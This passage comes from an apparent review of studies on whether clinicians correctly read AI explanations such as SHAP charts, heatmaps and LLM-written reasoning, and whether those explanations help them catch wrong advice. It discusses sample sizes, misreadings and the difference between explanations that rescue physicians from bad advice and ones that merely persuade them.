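Few evaluations of clinical explanations come close to these numbers. In the 31 studies that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed in 2025, the median sample was about 16 clinicians, and the range was 3 to 116. Only nine studies had 30 or more participants. Sixteen of the 31 relied on questionnaires, and most of the others used think-aloud sessions, interviews or a mixture of methods.

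Clinicians' views of the systems were mainly positive in 20 of the studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Favourable views are weak evidence that clinicians read the explanations correctly, and unfavourable results may be less likely to appear in the leading journals and conferences that the survey covered. In one of the studies, on neurological disorders, clinicians who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse. The evaluations also focused on clinicians, so they provide little evidence on whether researchers or officials need different explanations.

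A sample of 24 is too small to compare two screens if each person answers one question. Suppose 12 physicians see the old screen, which 40% of physicians misread, and 12 see a new one that nobody misreads. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for samples this small, would detect even this difference only 56% of the time. In the crossed design, with six people per cell, it would have about a one in ten chance of detecting the 25-point interaction.

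Small studies are much better at discovering that a misreading exists than at measuring how common it is. If a quarter of physicians make a certain error, a study in which 16 physicians think aloud will almost certainly include at least one who makes it. If only a tenth make it, the chance is still 81%. But if six of the 16 make the error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

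Other reviews have found further weaknesses. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, checked 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept only 82. They excluded 84 that reported no evaluation with users, 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, and 19 that left out details of the study. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on a common evaluation framework, which makes it hard to evaluate systems consistently. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey of 220 experiments on explanations across all fields. In most of them, the researchers didn't justify their sample size but still generalised beyond their participants.

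Larger experiments, such as the credit trial, have often recruited members of the public online, which is cheaper and easier than recruiting physicians. Hospitals could reach similar numbers by working together. If 20 of them used the same questions and each recruited ten physicians and ten researchers, they would have 400 participants, almost enough for the crossed design.

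## How accurately health workers read explanations

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested how accurately 30 clinicians read SHAP values on the display of the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). Fifteen were nurses and 15 were "providers", an American term for doctors and other staff who diagnose and prescribe. Each completed eight assessments using data from real, anonymous patients, and saw the display with and without SHAP values.

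The 30 clinicians made only five errors in total, so at least 25 of them made none. Accuracy can't have differed much between the two professions, because even if the nurses made all five errors, they were right in 115 of their 120 assessments (96%).

All 30 clinicians preferred the display with SHAP values. In all 240 assessments, including the five in which they misread the values, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result. Their reports therefore could not be used to identify who had misread the values.

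How much the 98% means depends on the questions clinicians were asked. The study's abstract doesn't give the questions or define a correct interpretation, and it mentions no question that couldn't be answered from the display. If clinicians only had to identify which measurement raised the score most, the result shows that they can read the display, but not whether they would recognise that it can't be used to tell whether lowering a patient's heart rate would reduce the risk of sepsis. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes the clinical interpretability of these SHAP values as "separately validated", and a hospital could easily take that to mean that both abilities were tested.

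The display may also be harder to misread than the chart for the woman on the ward, because the ImmunoScore doesn't use treatments as inputs and so has no equivalent of her −6 for antibiotics.

Medical knowledge can help clinicians give the right answer without reading the chart. In the German interviews by Haas and colleagues, ten of the 15 participants said the SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, to matter most, and it did. To tell whether clinicians read the chart or guessed, a study needs to include some patients whose most influential measurement is unexpected. Several of Watson's co-authors have worked for Prenosis, the company behind the test, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat their study.

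### What the percentages in a cancer explanation mean

Medical students did much worse when they had to identify what the numbers in an explanation meant. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at British universities on explanations of QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In an earlier experiment, a chart of the inputs' weights had not made British general practitioners trust QCancer more or follow it more often, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand.

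Participants read about fictional patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet. One was a 65-year-old woman who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer estimated her risk at 31.9%. The explanations compared her with a healthy 40-year-old woman who didn't smoke.

The researchers used two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 sets one input to its value in the comparison patient, leaves the others unchanged and records how much the output changes. The +18 and −20 from changing the ward patient's entries one at a time are examples of such changes.

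Occlusion-1 is simpler than SHAP, but its figures don't add up to the model's output. The six figures for the smoker total 108 percentage points, more than three times her estimated risk. Each symptom adds more to the estimate when the others are present, so the method counts their joint effect several times.

All participants saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". A reader could mistake the percentage points in that sentence for a percentage. Without the difficulty swallowing, the model's output would fall from 31.9% to about 1%, but a reader could think it would fall by less than a third.

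Each person assessed four patients, two for each type of explanation. They named the most important input and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanation. Then, on a new page, they chose one of four descriptions of what a percentage in the explanation meant. One description was correct for SHAP, one for Occlusion-1, and two were wrong for both. Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

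| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the most important input for at least three of four patients | 72% | 86% |
| Chose the right meaning, SHAP | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the right meaning, Occlusion-1 | about 24% | about 39% |
| Rated their own understanding, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Rated their own understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Rated their own understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

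Rago and colleagues report the results for meaning as odds, so the percentages in those two rows are approximate conversions. Most people could find the most important input. On meaning, however, only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. Neither group was clearly better with one method than with the other.

One of the wrong answers for SHAP was the description of Occlusion-1, that the percentage is how much the prediction changes when that one input changes. A physician who adds six points back to the woman's 20% makes the same mistake.

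The question about meaning was hard. Text beside each explanation defined the percentages, but participants had left that page before choosing an answer, so the question partly tested memory. The correct answer was also different for each method. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too difficult, but point out that the four descriptions were simple. Some of the failures must have come from misunderstanding, but the study can't show how many.

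Both groups of participants felt that they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, although neither group was clearly better at identifying what Occlusion-1 meant than what SHAP meant. Much of this preference seems to come from the format. When the researchers compared the formats separately, participants rated only the text clearly higher than the SHAP chart. The researchers combined the chart and the text when they analysed the question about meaning, so the results don't show whether people who read the text made fewer errors.

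Rago and colleagues didn't directly compare the students' understanding with the public's. The biggest gap in meaning was for Occlusion-1, but the plausible range was roughly 28% to 52% for the students and 9% to 38% for the public, so the gap could be due to chance. For SHAP, the public's estimate was slightly higher. The students were 22 years old on average, and experienced physicians might do better or worse.

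### Feeling informed and agreeing

Some health studies rely on clinicians' own reports of what they understood. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three health professionals first judged five invented patients using only a score from 0 to 3 and a recommendation. For the next five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot that placed the patient among earlier patients with known outcomes.

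Eighteen of the 23 participants found the SHAP chart easy to interpret, but the explanations did not significantly improve their reported understanding of the tool. Thirteen rated their understanding of when and why the model gives wrong recommendations the same as before, six rated it higher and four rated it lower.

The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because a sample of 23 people is too small to detect one. Everyone also saw the explanations second, when they had more practice but may have been less patient. Half of them finished the questionnaire within about 16 minutes, although the researchers had expected it to take 30.

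Wysocki and colleagues asked no factual questions about the explanations, but two of the patient cases indirectly tested whether participants knew the limits of the tool, CORONET. It considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, so it recommended sending both patients home, although they needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed this advice for the first patient, shown with the score alone, and 11 followed it for the second, shown with an explanation. Because the patients were different, the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

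A participant could have read every bar for the second patient correctly and still sent her home, because the chart showed how the model had used its inputs but not that those inputs left out other reasons to admit her.

Agreeing with an explanation is also different from understanding it. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an explanation based on SHAP. They judged whether the explanation matched their own reasoning, and on average agreed or somewhat agreed 96.9% of the time. That figure is close to the 98% in the sepsis study, but it doesn't measure how many people read the explanation correctly, because someone who misreads an explanation as confirming their own view will also agree with it.

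Such impressions matter because they affect trust. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites a study by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians who understood a system's logic tended to trust it more.

### Lay readers of radiology reports

A much larger experiment measured whether explanations helped people understand a medical text. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) showed 4,302 online workers in the United States a sentence from a radiology report and asked whether it described something normal or abnormal (*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*). One group had no help, a second saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and the words behind it, for example that the model associated "normal" and "clear" with a normal diagnosis.

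Each person judged a single sentence. The researchers compared the majority answer of three people with an expert's label, and found that explanations raised the odds of a correct majority answer by about 54%. The benefit was clearest for sentences that the group without help had got wrong:

| Sentences the group without help got wrong | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
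| The model's prediction was right | 76.4% correct | 88.9% correct |
| The model's prediction was wrong | 25% correct | 50% correct |

Genc and colleagues noticed that people often rejected a wrong prediction when the words given to explain it seemed irrelevant, such as "left" or "cochlear nerve" as signs of an abnormality. Such explanations are useful because they expose bad reasons. But the researchers did not ask participants about the explanations. Some participants may have seen that the model's reasons were poor, while others may have only reread the sentence more carefully because certain words stood out.

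The article also concludes that explanations helped more when the model was confident, but its regression results show a clear benefit only when the model's confidence was low.

The article shows that a simple explanation can help people interpret a report. It does not show how accurately health workers read explanations, because it gives no separate results for the about 780 participants who worked in health care. The data are also from 2019, and a list of two or three words is simpler than most clinical explanations.

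### Why high and low scores can both be right

The 98% in the sepsis study seems to conflict with the poor results on out-of-scope questions elsewhere. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* shows how both can be true, because its lay participants answered both kinds of question about the same type of chart, a ranking of inputs by importance. When the chart contained the answer, 68% were right, but when it didn't, only about 20% recognised this. (The 20% is an estimate from the study's regression results.)

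The same readers used the same type of chart, so the difference of almost 50 points must come from the questions. A clinician could likewise read the sepsis display almost perfectly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support.

Xuan and colleagues call explanations that can lead to this error "leaky". Such explanations leave out technical details for simplicity, including some that readers need to judge which conclusions are justified. In the interviews, when an explanation lacked information that participants wanted, they often made an assumption about how it worked without noticing.

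The cancer study's question about meaning was in scope, because the text beside the explanation contained the answer. But people could find the most important input without knowing what the percentages meant, which may be why so many found it and still got the question about meaning wrong.

A single score for "understanding" therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that physicians answer 98% of in-scope questions correctly and 20% of out-of-scope ones. These two rates come from different groups of people, so the combination is only an illustration:

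| Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| In-scope questions only | 98% |
| Half in scope, half out of scope | (98 + 20)/2 = 59% |
| The five questions about the woman's chart, four of them out of scope | (98 + 4 × 20)/5 ≈ 36% |

The physicians are equally good at reading in all three rows. A vendor could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the last.

Clinicians may do better or worse than lay readers on out-of-scope questions. The sepsis study could settle much of this by asking each clinician one more question about each of the eight patients, which is whether lowering the heart rate would reduce the risk of sepsis, with "cannot tell" as an option. That would give the researchers 240 answers to compare with the first 240.

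### Whether adapted explanations reduce misreading

None of these experiments adapted explanations to a profession, so none counted the errors that physicians and researchers each made with a physician's version and a researcher's version. They therefore don't show whether such adaptation reduces misreading in health care.

The cancer study comes closest, since both groups read the same explanations. The public rated the text version of Occlusion-1 about one point higher than the chart, while the students rated the two about equally. This difference is consistent with the groups needing different formats, but it could be due to chance, and the ratings measure how well people thought they understood. The participants were not practising physicians or researchers, and Rago and colleagues hadn't designed either format for a particular group.

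The sepsis study suggests that adapting the display to each profession would do little to improve simple reading. Nurses and providers used the same display, and neither profession can have misread it more than about 4% of the time, so a separate version for nurses could reduce errors only slightly. There may be much more room for improvement on out-of-scope questions, but a single clear warning could help both professions equally.

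Researchers often don't test an explanation on even one profession. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, found that no study using SHAP or a similar method had thoroughly validated the explanations with clinicians. Two studies compared a model's performance with clinicians' performance or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

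The best evidence for adapting explanations still comes from outside health care, in the credit trial of the Explanation Navigator, which fitted its replies to each person's question. For now, a hospital has more reason to fit an explanation to the reader's question than to the reader's job title.

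## Whether explanations help physicians notice wrong advice

Fitting an explanation to a physician's question benefits a patient only if it leads to better decisions about their care. The usual argument is that a physician who can see the reasons behind advice will reject it when the reasons are bad. This is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists explanations among the proposed remedies for over-reliance.

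The planted error suggested for testing, a lactate of 4.0 on the screen but 1.4 in the laboratory report, shows how an explanation could help. A physician who sees only the resulting alert may accept it, but one who also sees the 4.0 and remembers the report can tell that a typing error caused the alert.

This works only if the physician looks at the explanation, knows the true value and is willing to overrule the system. The fault also has to be visible in the explanation. In the earlier example of over-reliance, the system wrongly recommended routine observation even though both bars were right, so checking them would have given the physician no reason to reject the advice.

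Physicians may also be unsure of the right decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians chose treatments to stabilise circulation in patients with complicated sepsis. Without AI advice, they picked the best option in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Physicians who don't know the answer have little to check the advice against, so a plausible explanation may be enough to convince them.

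### Heatmaps that showed the fault

Explanations had an unusually good chance to work in an earlier experiment, because the faults were visible on the screen. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

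Participants assessed two patients unaided, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

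Unaided, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points clinicians lost when using the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The university's statement that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice is therefore too strong, since the heatmaps may have reversed more than half of the loss. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

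One likely reason is that many participants didn't know what to look for. Nearly 67% were unaware that models could be systematically biased, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can learn to recognise old age instead of pneumonia may think the colouring over the bones is a quirk of the display. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that more training might help, and that text might describe the model's behaviour better than images.

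Image explanations have also added little when nobody tampered with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because everyone saw the heatmaps last.

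Averages like these can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, the 2025 study of ten sonographers, predictions cut the average error in estimating a fetus's age from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. Explanations also made the group more confident. A hospital that looked only at the average error would miss that explanations may have made some sonographers both less accurate and more confident.

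### Drug doses in intensive care

Treatment decisions are harder to study than diagnoses because there is often no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how far advice shifted doctors' prescriptions instead of how often the doctors were right. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

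The AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, compared with no advice. It shifted the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore did not make the advice more persuasive, but the experiment can't show whether it would have protected anyone from a dangerous dose, because the researchers did not deliberately include any.

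Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had no effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or a simple list of inputs may be too crude to persuade anyone. Faced with 16 tiring decisions, doctors may also have quickly formed a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Some said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at around 2 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

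*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), a later study by the same team, tested dangerous advice directly. In a simulation suite, 19 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or deliberately extreme, and could then revise their doses. Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation, including the most important inputs and similar cases from the training data.

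Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations help physicians catch bad advice, we would expect physicians to study them more closely when the advice looks wrong.

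The physicians followed the safe recommendations much more closely than the unsafe ones. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the safe recommendations by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.30 for the unsafe ones. They seem to have recognised extreme doses from the dose itself, which is plausible because intensive care physicians know roughly how much of the drug a patient needs.

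This is a poor test of explanations in general. The sample was too small to detect a modest rise in attention and, more importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician who studied them would have found no sign of what had gone wrong, except perhaps that the reasons didn't fit the recommendation.

### Written reasons

Text explanations, which Jabbour and colleagues hoped might do better, have their own risk. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw a quarter of the images with the suggestion alone, and the rest with a heatmap, a written explanation or both.

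Across the images, the four formats led to similar accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They preferred the text, ranking it first or second in 78% of rankings, and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

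Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was clinically true. This matters because an explanation can be true while the advice is wrong. Suppose a system suggests that the woman has pneumonia and adds that there is a hazy area at the base of her right lung. The haze may really be there but come from fluid around the lung. The possible combinations have different effects on her physician:

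| | Explanation mostly true | Explanation mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| She has pneumonia | The physician rightly agrees | The physician may wrongly reject the diagnosis |
| She doesn't have pneumonia | The physician may wrongly agree | The physician may notice the error |

The results broadly followed this pattern. When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than with no explanation. When explanations were true for right suggestions and false for wrong ones, participants were most accurate if they saw both the text and a heatmap, scoring 7.1 points higher than with text alone. A heatmap over the wrong part of the chest may have given them a reason to doubt fluent text.

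An explanation can therefore expose bad advice by being visibly bad itself. Lay readers of radiology reports also benefited in this way in the experiment by Genc and colleagues, where they often rejected predictions explained by irrelevant words. If developers improve the explanations without improving the predictions, the remaining errors will have more convincing explanations, which could make them harder to notice.

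An explanation format can also be popular without preventing wrong diagnoses. In a survey from May 2026, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe showed 33 participants eight types of explanation for an AI's X-ray diagnoses. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 15% were medical students. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and participants trusted the wrong ones 50% of the time. They rated a written report combined with a box around the suspected disease highest, yet 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Each type of explanation came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so differences between types may only reflect how hard the images were.

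### Reasons from large language models

The system in Kayser's experiment learned its explanations from radiologists' reports. General-purpose language models can produce much longer arguments, and a randomised trial published in April 2026 seems at first to show that these help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

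Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice suggest otherwise. The ranges in this table depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

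| Format of the advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step argument as with almost no explanation, but they followed right ones more often. The group shown the argument also got slightly better advice, because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it produced an argument and in 15 when it didn't. Among the cases where the advice was equally correct across formats, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the argument and 89.6% without, and the argument had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the argument, so the benefit may be real,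 but it seems to come from accepting good advice more readily rather than from catching bad advice.

Physicians who saw the list of five did worst when the top diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the list had a wrong diagnosis at the top in seven cases, while the argument was wrong in only four, and the extra cases may have been harder for people too. But the gap is very large, which is a reason not to assume that more options make physicians more critical.

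In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of an AI model's advice separately from the effect of its reasoning. Twenty-eight physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved their diagnoses, but the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

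When the ten suggestions didn't include the right disease, physicians rarely improved, whether or not they read the reasoning. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that flawed output misleads physicians. However, they counted a physician as improved only if the right diagnosis appeared in a later answer, and a list without that diagnosis could hardly help physicians reach it. Some physicians did get worse, but the main result doesn't separate those who were misled from those who simply got no help. Physicians also rated the flawed suggestions as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed anything wrong.

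An older result suggests more directly that explanations persuade physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which language models' explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses shown to them, even though the explanations contained real errors.

### Experience and specialty

Physicians may need different explanations depending on their experience. The experiment that most clearly shows how experience affects resistance to wrong advice used no explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

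| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. General medical expertise may not be enough to notice wrong advice either. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

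Explanations may help less experienced physicians most, since they have the most to learn from them. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They all received a written diagnosis for each chest X-ray, and for half of the X-rays they also saw arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists. The 3.4-point increase among the radiologists was not statistically significant.

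This does not show that the two groups need different displays. Even when the true effects are equal, chance can easily produce a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other, and the radiologists had less room to improve. The arrows seemed to help the radiologists too on the one particularly hard X-ray. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so they were better than what software would produce.

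A more basic limitation is that all the advice in this experiment was correct, so participants scored a point whenever they agreed with it. The non-radiologists' scores would be the same whether the arrows helped them see the disease or made them more willing to agree. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal case and note that participants in their previous study often failed to reject wrong advice.

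The effect of experience varied in other experiments. In Chengdu, the language model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of physicians just out of residency and of senior physicians from other fields, but not those of blood specialists, who had done well from the start. Among the 86 intensive care doctors, experience was unrelated to how closely they followed the AI's fluid dose. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how closely they followed the vasopressor dose, and the more experienced doctors were, if anything, slightly closer to the AI's dose.

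Experience may affect how physicians use an explanation more than whether it helps them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a system that showed risk over time, the most important inputs and written recommendations. Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and looked for flaws in the system's logic. Junior clinicians explored less and used the display to organise their own analysis. Accuracy was about the same with the system as without it, but clinicians were more confident when they used it.

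This could be a reason to give junior physicians a screen that prompts them to check the inputs, as senior physicians do unprompted. But none of these studies has shown that a format which protects senior physicians fails junior ones, or the reverse. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step argument tended to beat the list of five among radiologists with less than 12 years' experience, among those with more, and among subspecialists diagnosing cases in their own field. If one format is better for everyone, a hospital doesn't need to adapt it to seniority, though it may still want to give junior physicians more training and closer supervision.

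### Rescue or persuasion

People who expect explanations to rescue physicians from bad advice and people who expect them to add persuasion can both cite experiments in which explanations raised accuracy. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a physician decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, as with a yes-or-no question. The change in accuracy that an explanation brings is then

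$$\Delta A = q\,\Delta r-(1-q)\,\Delta w$$

where $q$ is the share of the advice that is right, $\Delta r$ is the change in how often physicians follow right advice, and $\Delta w$ is the change in how often they follow wrong advice. An explanation that rescues physicians makes $\Delta w$ negative. One that merely persuades makes both rates rise.

If an explanation makes physicians five percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the system is right. If the system is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by four points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5). If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often, accuracy falls. An improvement in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps physicians notice wrong advice, and an experiment in which all the advice is right provides no evidence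 of this.

This may be partly why reviews find such inconsistent results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The studies also used different tasks and types of explanation, so the count is little help in predicting how any one screen would affect performance.

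*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) examined supporting citations rather than explanations of the model. Advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one.

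Citations were associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in useful changes of mind and 57 points in harmful ones. If the citations caused both increases, they would help overall only where the model was right in more than 57% of such disagreements with physicians (0.43 × 57 ≈ 0.57 × 43). A good model should easily exceed that threshold, so citations can improve physicians' results overall even if they make physicians much more likely to accept wrong advice. However, the citations may not be the whole cause, since advice that came with a citation may also have been more plausible in other ways.

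The evidence that explanations persuade physicians to follow advice is therefore stronger for fluent text and citations than for charts. In the dosing experiment, a list of inputs persuaded doctors no more than the bare recommendation did, and Jabbour's heatmaps probably reduced the harm from bad advice slightly, if they had any effect. The evidence that explanations help physicians notice wrong advice is strongest where the explanation reveals a mistake that the physician knows enough to recognise. None of these experiments measured whether physicians had read the explanations correctly, so they can't show how many followed wrong advice because they misread the explanation and how many understood it and followed the advice anyway.

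For the woman's screen, this favours facts her physician can check over reasons that merely sound convincing. The line "lactate of 4.0 mmol/L" would be more useful with a link to the laboratory report, because the physician could then spot a typing error in seconds. A well-written paragraph about why high lactate is dangerous would be true, but it would make the wrong alert harder to reject.
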